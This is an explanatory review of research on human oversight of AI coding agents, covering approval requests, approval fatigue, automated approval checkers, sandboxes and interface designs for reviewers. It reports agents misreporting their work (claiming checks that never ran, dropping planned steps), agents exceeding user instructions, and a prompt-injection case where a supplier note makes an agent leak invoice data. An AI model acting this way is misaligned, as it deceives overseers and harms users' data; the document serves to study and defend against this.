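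Some developers connect reading code with being answerable to others. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' study, the developer who approved every line explained that colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% chose unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing an AI-written change and ask for more information, about twice as many as for human-written code. This suggests that people don't always review less carefully when nobody is clearly responsible.

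Another developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought that people should be "100% responsible" for the tests. If the tests fully captured what the software had to do, nobody would need to look at the code. Someone who works this way would read none of the code but could feel as responsible for the software as a colleague who reads all of it. Similarly, a developer who lets an agent act freely on a test copy of a project and reviews only the result could feel as responsible as one who approves each action.

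## Approving the actions agents ask to take

Many developers who review an agent's finished code also approve or deny certain actions while it is working. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, then writes a *shell command* (a line of text that makes the computer run a program) to build the project. The software around the agent compares the command with a list of rules. If the rules neither allow nor forbid it, work pauses and an *approval request* appears, showing the command and options such as "allow", "allow and don't ask again" and "deny". If the developer allows it, the program runs with the developer's own access to the computer. The agent then reads the result and chooses its next step. One session can contain hundreds of steps.

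Products differ in which actions need a user's approval. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required approval by default for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users could set rules that always allowed particular commands, or turn off the approval requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

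Answering an agent's request to act is a different task from reviewing code. A code reviewer has the changes on screen, can return to them later, and can usually reject them before they do any harm. Someone answering a request has to predict what an action will do, often while busy with something else. Some effects also never appear in the diff, such as a command reading a file of passwords or deleting a folder of photographs.

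### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Delegation to Action Approval* whether developers who review code carefully are just as careful about the actions agents ask to take. In their survey, led by researchers at North Carolina State University, 203 developers who used coding agents reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review.

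Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action this way. The share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other outside services. If these habits were unrelated, at least 80% of developers would have had one or more of them, rather than 64%, so the habits seem to be concentrated in the same people.

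| Group of developers | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents | 70% |
| Knew of none | 43% |

The gap between careful code reviewers and other developers could easily be due to chance, though the survey is too small to rule out a larger gap. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

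Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review the agents' requests less closely. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as planning and testing, with approval of the seven types of action. More autonomy went with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 comparisons, and it did not reliably go with less in any of them. The correlations were weak to moderate, between 0.16 and 0.43. Developers who granted more autonomy also did not compensate with other safeguards.

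People who knew about incidents were not more careful about approving actions, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But people who approve actions freely have more chances to see an agent do something alarming, so their habits may be the reason they know about incidents.

These results are all correlations between self-reports. Respondents may misremember what they do or disagree about what counts as close review. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible, so the survey cannot show how much of this behaviour is complacency.

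In the survey, 46% of respondents worried that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These may not be the same people, but time pressure can lead someone to approve code while still worrying about being blamed for it.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

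Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own records of Claude Code usage, which avoid the problems of self-report. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and typically lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic suggests that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action before it happens to watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

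The figures fit this explanation but do not establish it. Someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer stop an action by denying it, so they may interrupt more without paying more attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Because the company reports averages, the people who interrupt may not be the ones who approve automatically.

The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. In 32% of cases, users were adding technical context or correcting the agent, which suggests they were following its work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise in automatic approval is also ambiguous, since some users may have found a setting they would have preferred from the start.

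Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help.

Even attentive monitoring catches different problems from approval. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Observers have time to notice a misunderstanding because it develops over several minutes, whereas a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone can stop it. Monitoring can therefore replace approval only for mistakes that people can reverse.

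### Approval fatigue

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how attention fades as requests pile up. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about requests, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

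A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Interviewees also approved requests more quickly when they had a deadline.

About 77% of them looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Focusing on these requests is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if people notice that a request is unusual.

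Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

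The decline fits approval fatigue, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The test was also artificial, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. People protecting their own work might do better. Nobody measured how responsible the testers felt, so it is unclear whether they approved the command out of indifference, inattention or trust in the study's organisers.

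Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, but this figure alone is weak evidence of neglect because most requests are probably harmless. The same ambiguity affects proposed systems that learn from a person's past approvals which actions to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if those approvals came from fatigue or a deadline, such a system would keep allowing actions that the person had approved without paying attention.

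### Requests that do not show the consequences

A person can also read a request carefully and still not learn what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the request was uninformative in 31, with a few reports involving both.

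For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Building a project can also run a hidden script that copies the developer's login keys. The request shows only the command, so reading it has almost no chance of exposing the problem. Making the reader feel more responsible would help only if they also inspected the file.

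People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful sessions, so these counts do not show how often approval fails, but they do show different ways it fails. People may turn requests off and never see the explanation, or they may read everything on the screen and still lack the information they need because the request is uninformative.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval requests that give the user more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent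 made the file.

The researchers compared four approval screens. Each of 80 volunteers used one of them to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
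| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the estimated effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than they normally would.

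The better screens also took about twice as long as the simplest one. The extra 17 seconds per request would add up to nearly half an hour over a hundred requests, so more informative requests may be practical only if there are fewer of them.

### Asking less often

Agents can ask less often if several steps are grouped into one check. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of a 30-step task, a user who checks only at the end must have 28 steps redone. A check at step 10 would reduce that to eight. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks to minimise the expected total task time, including time spent finding and correcting mistakes. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checks than when people checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. This shows that well-placed checks can save time,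 but not that people become better at refusing dangerous actions.

Agents can also ask users to approve a plan before work begins. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. A plan is easier to judge against what the user wants, and users see fewer of them. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. An approved plan may also be an unreliable guide to what the agent does, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents dropped over a quarter of their planned steps.

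Users can also set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three arrangements among 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

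One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and left the other ten for the group to decide, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The group that decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, compared with 54% in the group with an AI filter and 40% in the group with rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people who used them became more permissive. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action.

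These results don't fit well with the idea that fewer requests will make people more careful. People who had written rules may have assumed that any request that reached them was already fairly safe, though Yan did not test this. The session was probably too short to cause much fatigue, so there was little for fewer requests to relieve. Some people may also have approved actions because they wanted them. For example, almost everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as going too far because the user had not asked for it.

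### Letting software approve

Automatic approval reduces requests further by having software decide which actions are safe. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read and search files without asking, and can also edit files within the project, where the developer can review the changes later. A separate AI model checks most other actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised.

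This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the model into a bad decision with a false justification. Including the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the model worse at spotting actions that exceeded the user's instructions. A person reading the same explanations could be misled too.

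In Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that it was better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. The comparison also used testers who had little at stake rather than careful experts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

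### Limiting the damage and undoing it

Willison would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a bad decision does less harm. A *sandbox* does this by confining an agent to certain files or services. It also makes quick approval more reasonable. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees paid less attention to requests when they worked in a sandbox.

But a sandbox's limits are hard to set. Zhong and colleagues found poorly fitting sandboxes in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, which led to repeated requests to run commands outside them and pushed users to turn them off. Others left valuable files accessible to the agent.

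Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It shows the agent which files each command changed and lets the agent undo those changes. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documents. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still have rejected them.

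On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Codex, which uses a sandbox, also needed 0.4. A program stood in for the user and always gave permission, so the tests measure how many decisions each system requires, not how well people make them.

Undoing an agent's changes can't make a stolen password secret again, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens files in sensitive places. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether an action is reversible, which would help people focus on the irreversible ones. YoloFS leaves other decisions until the end of the session, when the user gets a list of changed files. This is much like reviewing a pull request, where people approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents.

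## Interfaces built to keep the reviewer involved

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer harmful requests when the screen gave them the facts and stated the consequence. The experiment had already handed them a decision, but when an agent decides by itself, its overseer must first realise that a decision is worth taking over. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested which explanations lead people to do this.

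Their 72 participants each worked with a simulated firefighting robot, in a scenario based on one the Rotterdam Fire Brigade uses. The robot searched 14 offices for victims and fires, with limited time before the building might collapse. Some decisions were moral, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person.

The agent controlling the robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, from 0 to 6. It kept the less sensitive decisions and handed over the rest. The predictions came from formulas that the researchers had fitted to ratings by 54 people. The formula for sending in a rescuer was:

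Sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × R − 1.91 × T − 0.48 × D

- R is the number of minutes until the building might collapse.
- T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit, and otherwise 0.
- D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire, and otherwise 0.

If the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is close to the source, the sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.00 − 0.48, or about 4.0. Each participant worked with a less autonomous agent, which handed over any decision above 3.5, and a more autonomous one, which handed over only those above 5.0. In this example, the first agent would leave the decision to the participant and the second would make it itself. Participants could always take a decision back from the agent or give it one of theirs.

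| Measure | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions given to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the agent's morals (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in its competence (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Stated agreement with who decided (average rank) | 80.4 | 64.6 |
| Decisions left with whoever the agent chose (average rank) | 87.3 | 57.7 |
| "Meaningful human control" | 50.6% | 46.9% |

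All 144 scores, two per person, were ranked from lowest to highest. Every difference in people's responses was statistically reliable except the difference in trust in competence.

People overrode the more autonomous agent more often, which we would not expect if autonomy made them passive. But that agent also kept the sensitive decisions that people were most likely to want to make themselves. The survey suggested that people become uncomfortable with a machine deciding once sensitivity passes 4.2. When sensitivity was between 4.2 and 5.0, participants took back an average of only 27% of the decisions this agent had kept.

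Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the agents, although one gave them almost four times as many decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement, but those 22 are less than a third of all participants.

A participant could also score badly on meaningful human control because of a poor memory. The score is the lowest of a participant's results on five measures, and the lowest was most often a quiz about the agent, with questions such as which victim it had found in office 9.

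### Consequences and feature weights

Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. All three described the situation and the options, and stated who would decide and how sensitive the decision was. The basic message contained only this information. The second kind added a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the predicted sensitivity. The third added a list of possible good and bad consequences of each option.

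The kind of message made no reliable difference to trust or to the control score, but people who saw consequences left fewer decisions where the agent had put them (average rank 59, compared with 78 for feature weights and 80 for the basic message). They mostly moved decisions to themselves. With the more autonomous agent, they took over more decisions as sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such increase.

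Verhagen and colleagues suggest that listing consequences prompts people to take responsibility because it meets the epistemic condition, which requires a person to know what might follow from an act. A chart may show that a high temperature made the rescue more sensitive, but the person must still work out that a firefighter could be hurt. A list of consequences connects the decision directly to the people it affects. Participants could already take the decision back, so this knowledge may have been what they lacked.

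The evidence that people felt more responsible is thin. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen consequences cited control or responsibility five times as a reason for taking decisions back, compared with four times among those who had seen feature weights and never among those with the basic message. Feature weights may therefore also make people think about responsibility, though the numbers are small.

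The questionnaire results leave this unclear. In one questionnaire, participants rated how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent for bad outcomes, but the researchers averaged the two ratings, so a participant who shifted two points of responsibility from themselves to the agent would have had the same score. In another, participants rated whether they felt responsible for the victims and firefighters, but the researchers combined this rating with six others into a single score.

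The effect on behaviour was also small. The association between the kind of message and what people did was 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. This calculation treated each decision as independent, although each person faced many. Messages about consequences may also make people feel less able to keep up. People's sense of keeping up, which included time pressure and keeping an overview, was the lowest of the five control measures in 24% of cases with these messages and about 17% with either other message.

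The researchers did not plant errors in the agent's decisions, so they could not test whether people who took back more decisions also caught more mistakes. Most participants rescued every victim regardless of which message they saw. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand, knowing what could happen in the game. An agent doing open-ended work would have to predict the consequences itself and might leave out the most important one.

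### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer, rather than giving them more information. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed data from 199 people, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, an error that anyone could notice by looking carefully at the photograph.

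The researchers tried three forms of forcing:

- **Deciding first.** People chose an answer without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Waiting.** People saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Requesting.** People saw the suggestion and its explanation only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had no AI.

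| Result | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient to replace, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole answer right, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Accepted the AI's whole wrong answer | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing improved error detection by making people less likely to follow the AI to the wrong ingredient. People also accepted the AI's whole wrong answer slightly less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people did much worse than people with no AI on meals where the AI gave wrong advice, recovering less than half of the accuracy lost to that advice.

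Performance across all meals did not improve. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. The AI gave wrong advice on three of every twelve scored meals. For the other meals, the averages in the table imply that people found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time when they saw the AI's advice immediately, and roughly 67% of the time with forcing.

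Forcing therefore gained about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If e is the AI's error rate and all mistakes matter equally, forcing improves accuracy when:

19 × e > 5 × (1 − e)

This holds when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The exact figure means little, because the loss is an estimate and people might behave differently with a better AI. But the calculation shows why a design that helps people catch errors can still make their decisions worse when errors are rare. If following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, forcing is worthwhile at a much lower error rate.

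### Why forcing works, and for whom

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, forcing reduces the effort people save by accepting the AI's answer. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway may as well look at the plate. This fits the results of the two life-support experiments, since people checked more in the one where approving quickly saved no time.

Deciding first might also increase felt responsibility, because a person who has chosen an answer may see the outcome as theirs. If this effect were important, deciding first should have worked better than waiting, but the three designs did not differ reliably. Each design had too few users to rule out a modest difference, and the researchers didn't ask how responsible people felt.

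Users found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for seeing the AI immediately. They also trusted the AI a little less and were less keen to use it often, but neither difference was reliable across the whole group. Among people with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy demanding thought, willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with forcing. It did not fall among other people.

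People with a high need for cognition liked forcing less but may have gained more from it. When the AI was wrong, they gave a completely right answer 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. For other people, the rise from 3% to about 6% could have been chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing might widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. However, both groups became much better at finding the ingredient to replace, rising from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The case for a wider gap therefore depends on the harder measure, giving a completely right answer, and on separate tests of each group, which are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of their gains.

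*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, describes a more recent experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forms of forcing failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Forcing can make people think more, but this helps only if they have something to check the answer against. Someone who looks again at a plate can see the rice that the AI missed, but looking again at a patient's file may not reveal whether the patient will become violent.

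*AI Watchdog* also mentions a study in which showing people part of an AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but showing the whole solution reduced it more. Withholding information to make people think can also deprive them of evidence they need.

### Questions about an agent's plan

Developers often judge an agent's work against its plan, but the plan may be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about a plan would help people find mistakes in it.

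In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained one mistake each: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any mistake. Participants judged how ready the work was, answered any forcing questions, then judged it again and wrote feedback.

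One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second group had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the "what if" question, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Doing both exercises had no reliable benefit either. The abstract's claim that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively is therefore broader than the results support.

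A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. In it, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. But people also did better on the tasks with mistakes, whereas in the unadjusted results they did worse. One possible explanation is that right and wrong answers were accidentally swapped in this analysis. If they were, the question about assumptions helped people more than the main comparison suggests; otherwise, it made their feedback less accurate.

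Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in turn, yet 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If impatient people were more likely to leave, those who remained would look more careful. The effort of answering questions can't fully explain the dropout, since 59 people finished in the group that had to answer both sets of questions.

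The control group was also a demanding comparison because its members rated every draft twice and wrote feedback, with the chance of a bonus for good feedback. These tasks already made people stop and look at drafts they would otherwise have accepted at a glance, which left less for the extra questions to improve.

The questions did not measurably increase people's overall mental effort. Users considered the "what if" question more helpful, but results on faulty drafts were worst with it, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the wrong one.

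Ghosh and colleagues also cite research by Swaroop and colleagues on "over-reliers", people who put in less effort when an AI helps them and feel that they have less agency and choice. The claim about autonomy and responsibility predicts this combination. But the description does not show whether the lower effort or the feelings came first, and people who make little effort have good reason to feel that they contributed little.

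### Having to answer for the result

Cognitive forcing makes people think at the moment of decision, while accountability gives them a reason to think because they know they may have to justify the result. Accountability is the most direct way to influence how responsible people feel.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how accountability affected people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. People made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The effect depended on what they were accountable for, so telling people that someone is watching is not enough. The study is evidence of better error detection in a task where people could check the aid against other instruments.

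A mere reminder of responsibility asks less of people, which may be why it hardly changed how much they checked in *Check the box!*.

An organisation that wants to hold people accountable for accuracy needs to measure it, but usually can't tell which of an agent's actions were wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

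Planted errors are a better test than review times because they measure detection directly. But a few planted errors give little information about any one reviewer, since someone who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from two to eight out of ten. A miss can also reflect a lack of skill, as with the beginners who fixed few of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. Holding such reviewers more accountable would not teach them what to look for.

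Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the records to judge reviewers' performance. Reviewers may also try to score well on the measure without reviewing carefully. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave a window open for two minutes without reading it.

Incentives can also undermine accountability. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the work is approved, but they do not test either measure. Separation is hard to apply to most agents, since the person who approves an action is usually the person who wants the job finished.

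Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Unless developers separate good approvals from careless ones, agents could learn to write summaries that tired reviewers approve without reading closely.

### Graders who did the work again

Some people feel responsible without being prompted, but this does not always make them good overseers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience oversaw an AI that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

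Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they didn't have enough time to do this and that it saved no work. One group linked its discomfort to feeling responsible for possible errors. One member argued that somebody had to answer for the grade, and "we can't say it is the AI".

Felt responsibility seems to have led to more review here, which is consistent with the claim, but the extra review was badly directed. Habit is another possible explanation. One grader knew the job was to oversee the AI but went back to old habits because the answers were laid out like an ordinary exam.

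Later, participants worked out more selective strategies. Some would look at extreme marks or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others would check the marks of students who had narrowly failed, because an error there would do the most harm. Some suggested starting with the marks the AI was least confident about. These strategies reduce effort, but starting with low-confidence marks depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong. Others preferred to check whichever answers were easiest or most fun, which would make the job more bearable but wouldn't help them find more errors.

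Two groups designed their own interfaces without buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, keeping only a single button to finish the task, because they thought that deciding on every test would draw people back into grading. This is almost the opposite of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to each decision. Removing these buttons could save the overseer's attention for the tests that need it, but it also removes any record of which tests the overseer looked at.

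Some participants wanted the AI to seem like a colleague they could discuss a mark and share responsibility with. One group drew a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues warn that such designs might increase bias and over-reliance. The designs might also make people feel less responsible, since people in several of the experiments on sense of agency felt less in control beside a partner that seemed to decide for itself.

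The researchers turned these ideas into 12 points for designers to consider, including giving overseers varied work, a clear role, feedback on their interventions and contact with colleagues. The points draw on the workshops and on a theory of what makes work satisfying. The researchers did not test whether people using the resulting interfaces found more errors.

### Three months of reading chats

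In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course that gave 159 students an AI learning assistant. As part of their normal jobs, the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

By the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors were describing the work as tiring, boring and tedious. They had plenty of freedom in how to do it, and the workload was manageable. They were more troubled that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students, so it had no effect on the assistant for two months.

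Reviewers who feel responsible may still be unable to prevent harm. The inequality for when reviewing is worthwhile includes the chance that a review will catch an error in time to prevent the loss. A tutor may care a great deal about students, but reading a finished conversation can't help the student who had it, and feedback that no one uses can't help the next one. Feeling more responsible would make that tutor worry more without making the reviews more useful.

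In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| Filters for choosing which conversations to read | Seven of the eight valued the control |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created "a sense of community" |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but too rare |
| One revision of the assistant, based on their feedback | It made the purpose clearer, but they wanted continual changes |
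| Messages to students | Some used them to correct specific mistakes; students could not reply |
| A list of conversations saved for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |

After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which includes understanding the job and knowing how well one is doing it. Although the tutors praised the sharing page, all but one rated the work as no more sociable than before. The researchers suggest that the page may have made tutors more aware of what was missing. Ratings of how tolerable the work was fell somewhat over the term, perhaps because the tutors became busier with their own studies.

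These ratings can't show what effect each change had, because the study tested six changes at once with eight tutors over about three weeks. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, but not whether they found more of the assistant's errors. A filter may make errors easier to miss if tutors use it to choose the most interesting conversations and the errors are in the dull ones.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite in another. They asked for a common standard so that their feedback would be fair. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue that no interface can supply this, because someone with authority over the course has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until that is decided, it is hard to measure how well the tutors detect errors or to hold them accountable for missing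 any.

Some tutors found the work rewarding because they learned from the assistant's answers. But the researchers warn that an overseer who learns from the AI what a good answer looks like may gradually lose the independent judgement needed to notice when the AI is wrong.

### New explanations for agents that act

The tutors read conversations, which are written for people to follow. An agent's work can be harder to follow because it may be spread across dozens of steps and several cooperating agents. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that people need less routine conversation with such systems but more explanation of what they do, and propose three kinds of explanation.

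*Action-process explanations* list, in order, the steps an agent plans to take or has taken, with the reason for each and the part of the system that carries it out. For example, if a company asks an agent to publicize a new product, the explanation might label one step as gathering news coverage and another as drafting a letter to a journalist. The first label could prompt the user to check the sources, and the second could prompt them to check that the letter conveys what they meant.

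*Uncertainty explanations* list the agent's assumptions, the information it lacked and the least reliable parts of its work. For example, if the agent had found only two articles about a competitor, the user would learn this before relying on its conclusions.

*Coordination explanations* describe how several agents divided the work and settled disagreements. They would show the user whether the agents reached their conclusions independently. This matters because people may trust a result more when three agents agree on it, but the agents' agreement is weak evidence if all three relied on the same article.

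All three would mainly affect people's ability to detect errors. They might also reduce effort by directing attention to the steps most likely to be wrong. They could either increase or decrease people's sense of responsibility. Jang and Sundar think people may scrutinise a system less when they don't recognise it as the source of an action, so a clear account of which agent did what might encourage scrutiny. But it could also encourage people to hold the agents responsible, as Matschak and colleagues proposed for simpler explanations.

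These ideas are untested. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* is a position paper and reports no experiment. The explanations would also have to be accurate, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that some coding agents reported checks that never took place. Uncertainty explanations are also limited because a system may fail to identify what it is uncertain about, a problem Jang and Sundar partly acknowledge. A report that flags two doubtful steps could make a user less likely to notice a third that it missed.

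More explanation also gives users more to read. Jang and Sundar observe that ChatGPT's agent mode already shows more steps than users can review, which may discourage them from overseeing it at all. They suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when, and cite evidence that people felt more in control when they could adjust the tone and length of an AI's answers. But people can feel in control and still miss mistakes, and the users who most need an explanation may turn it off.

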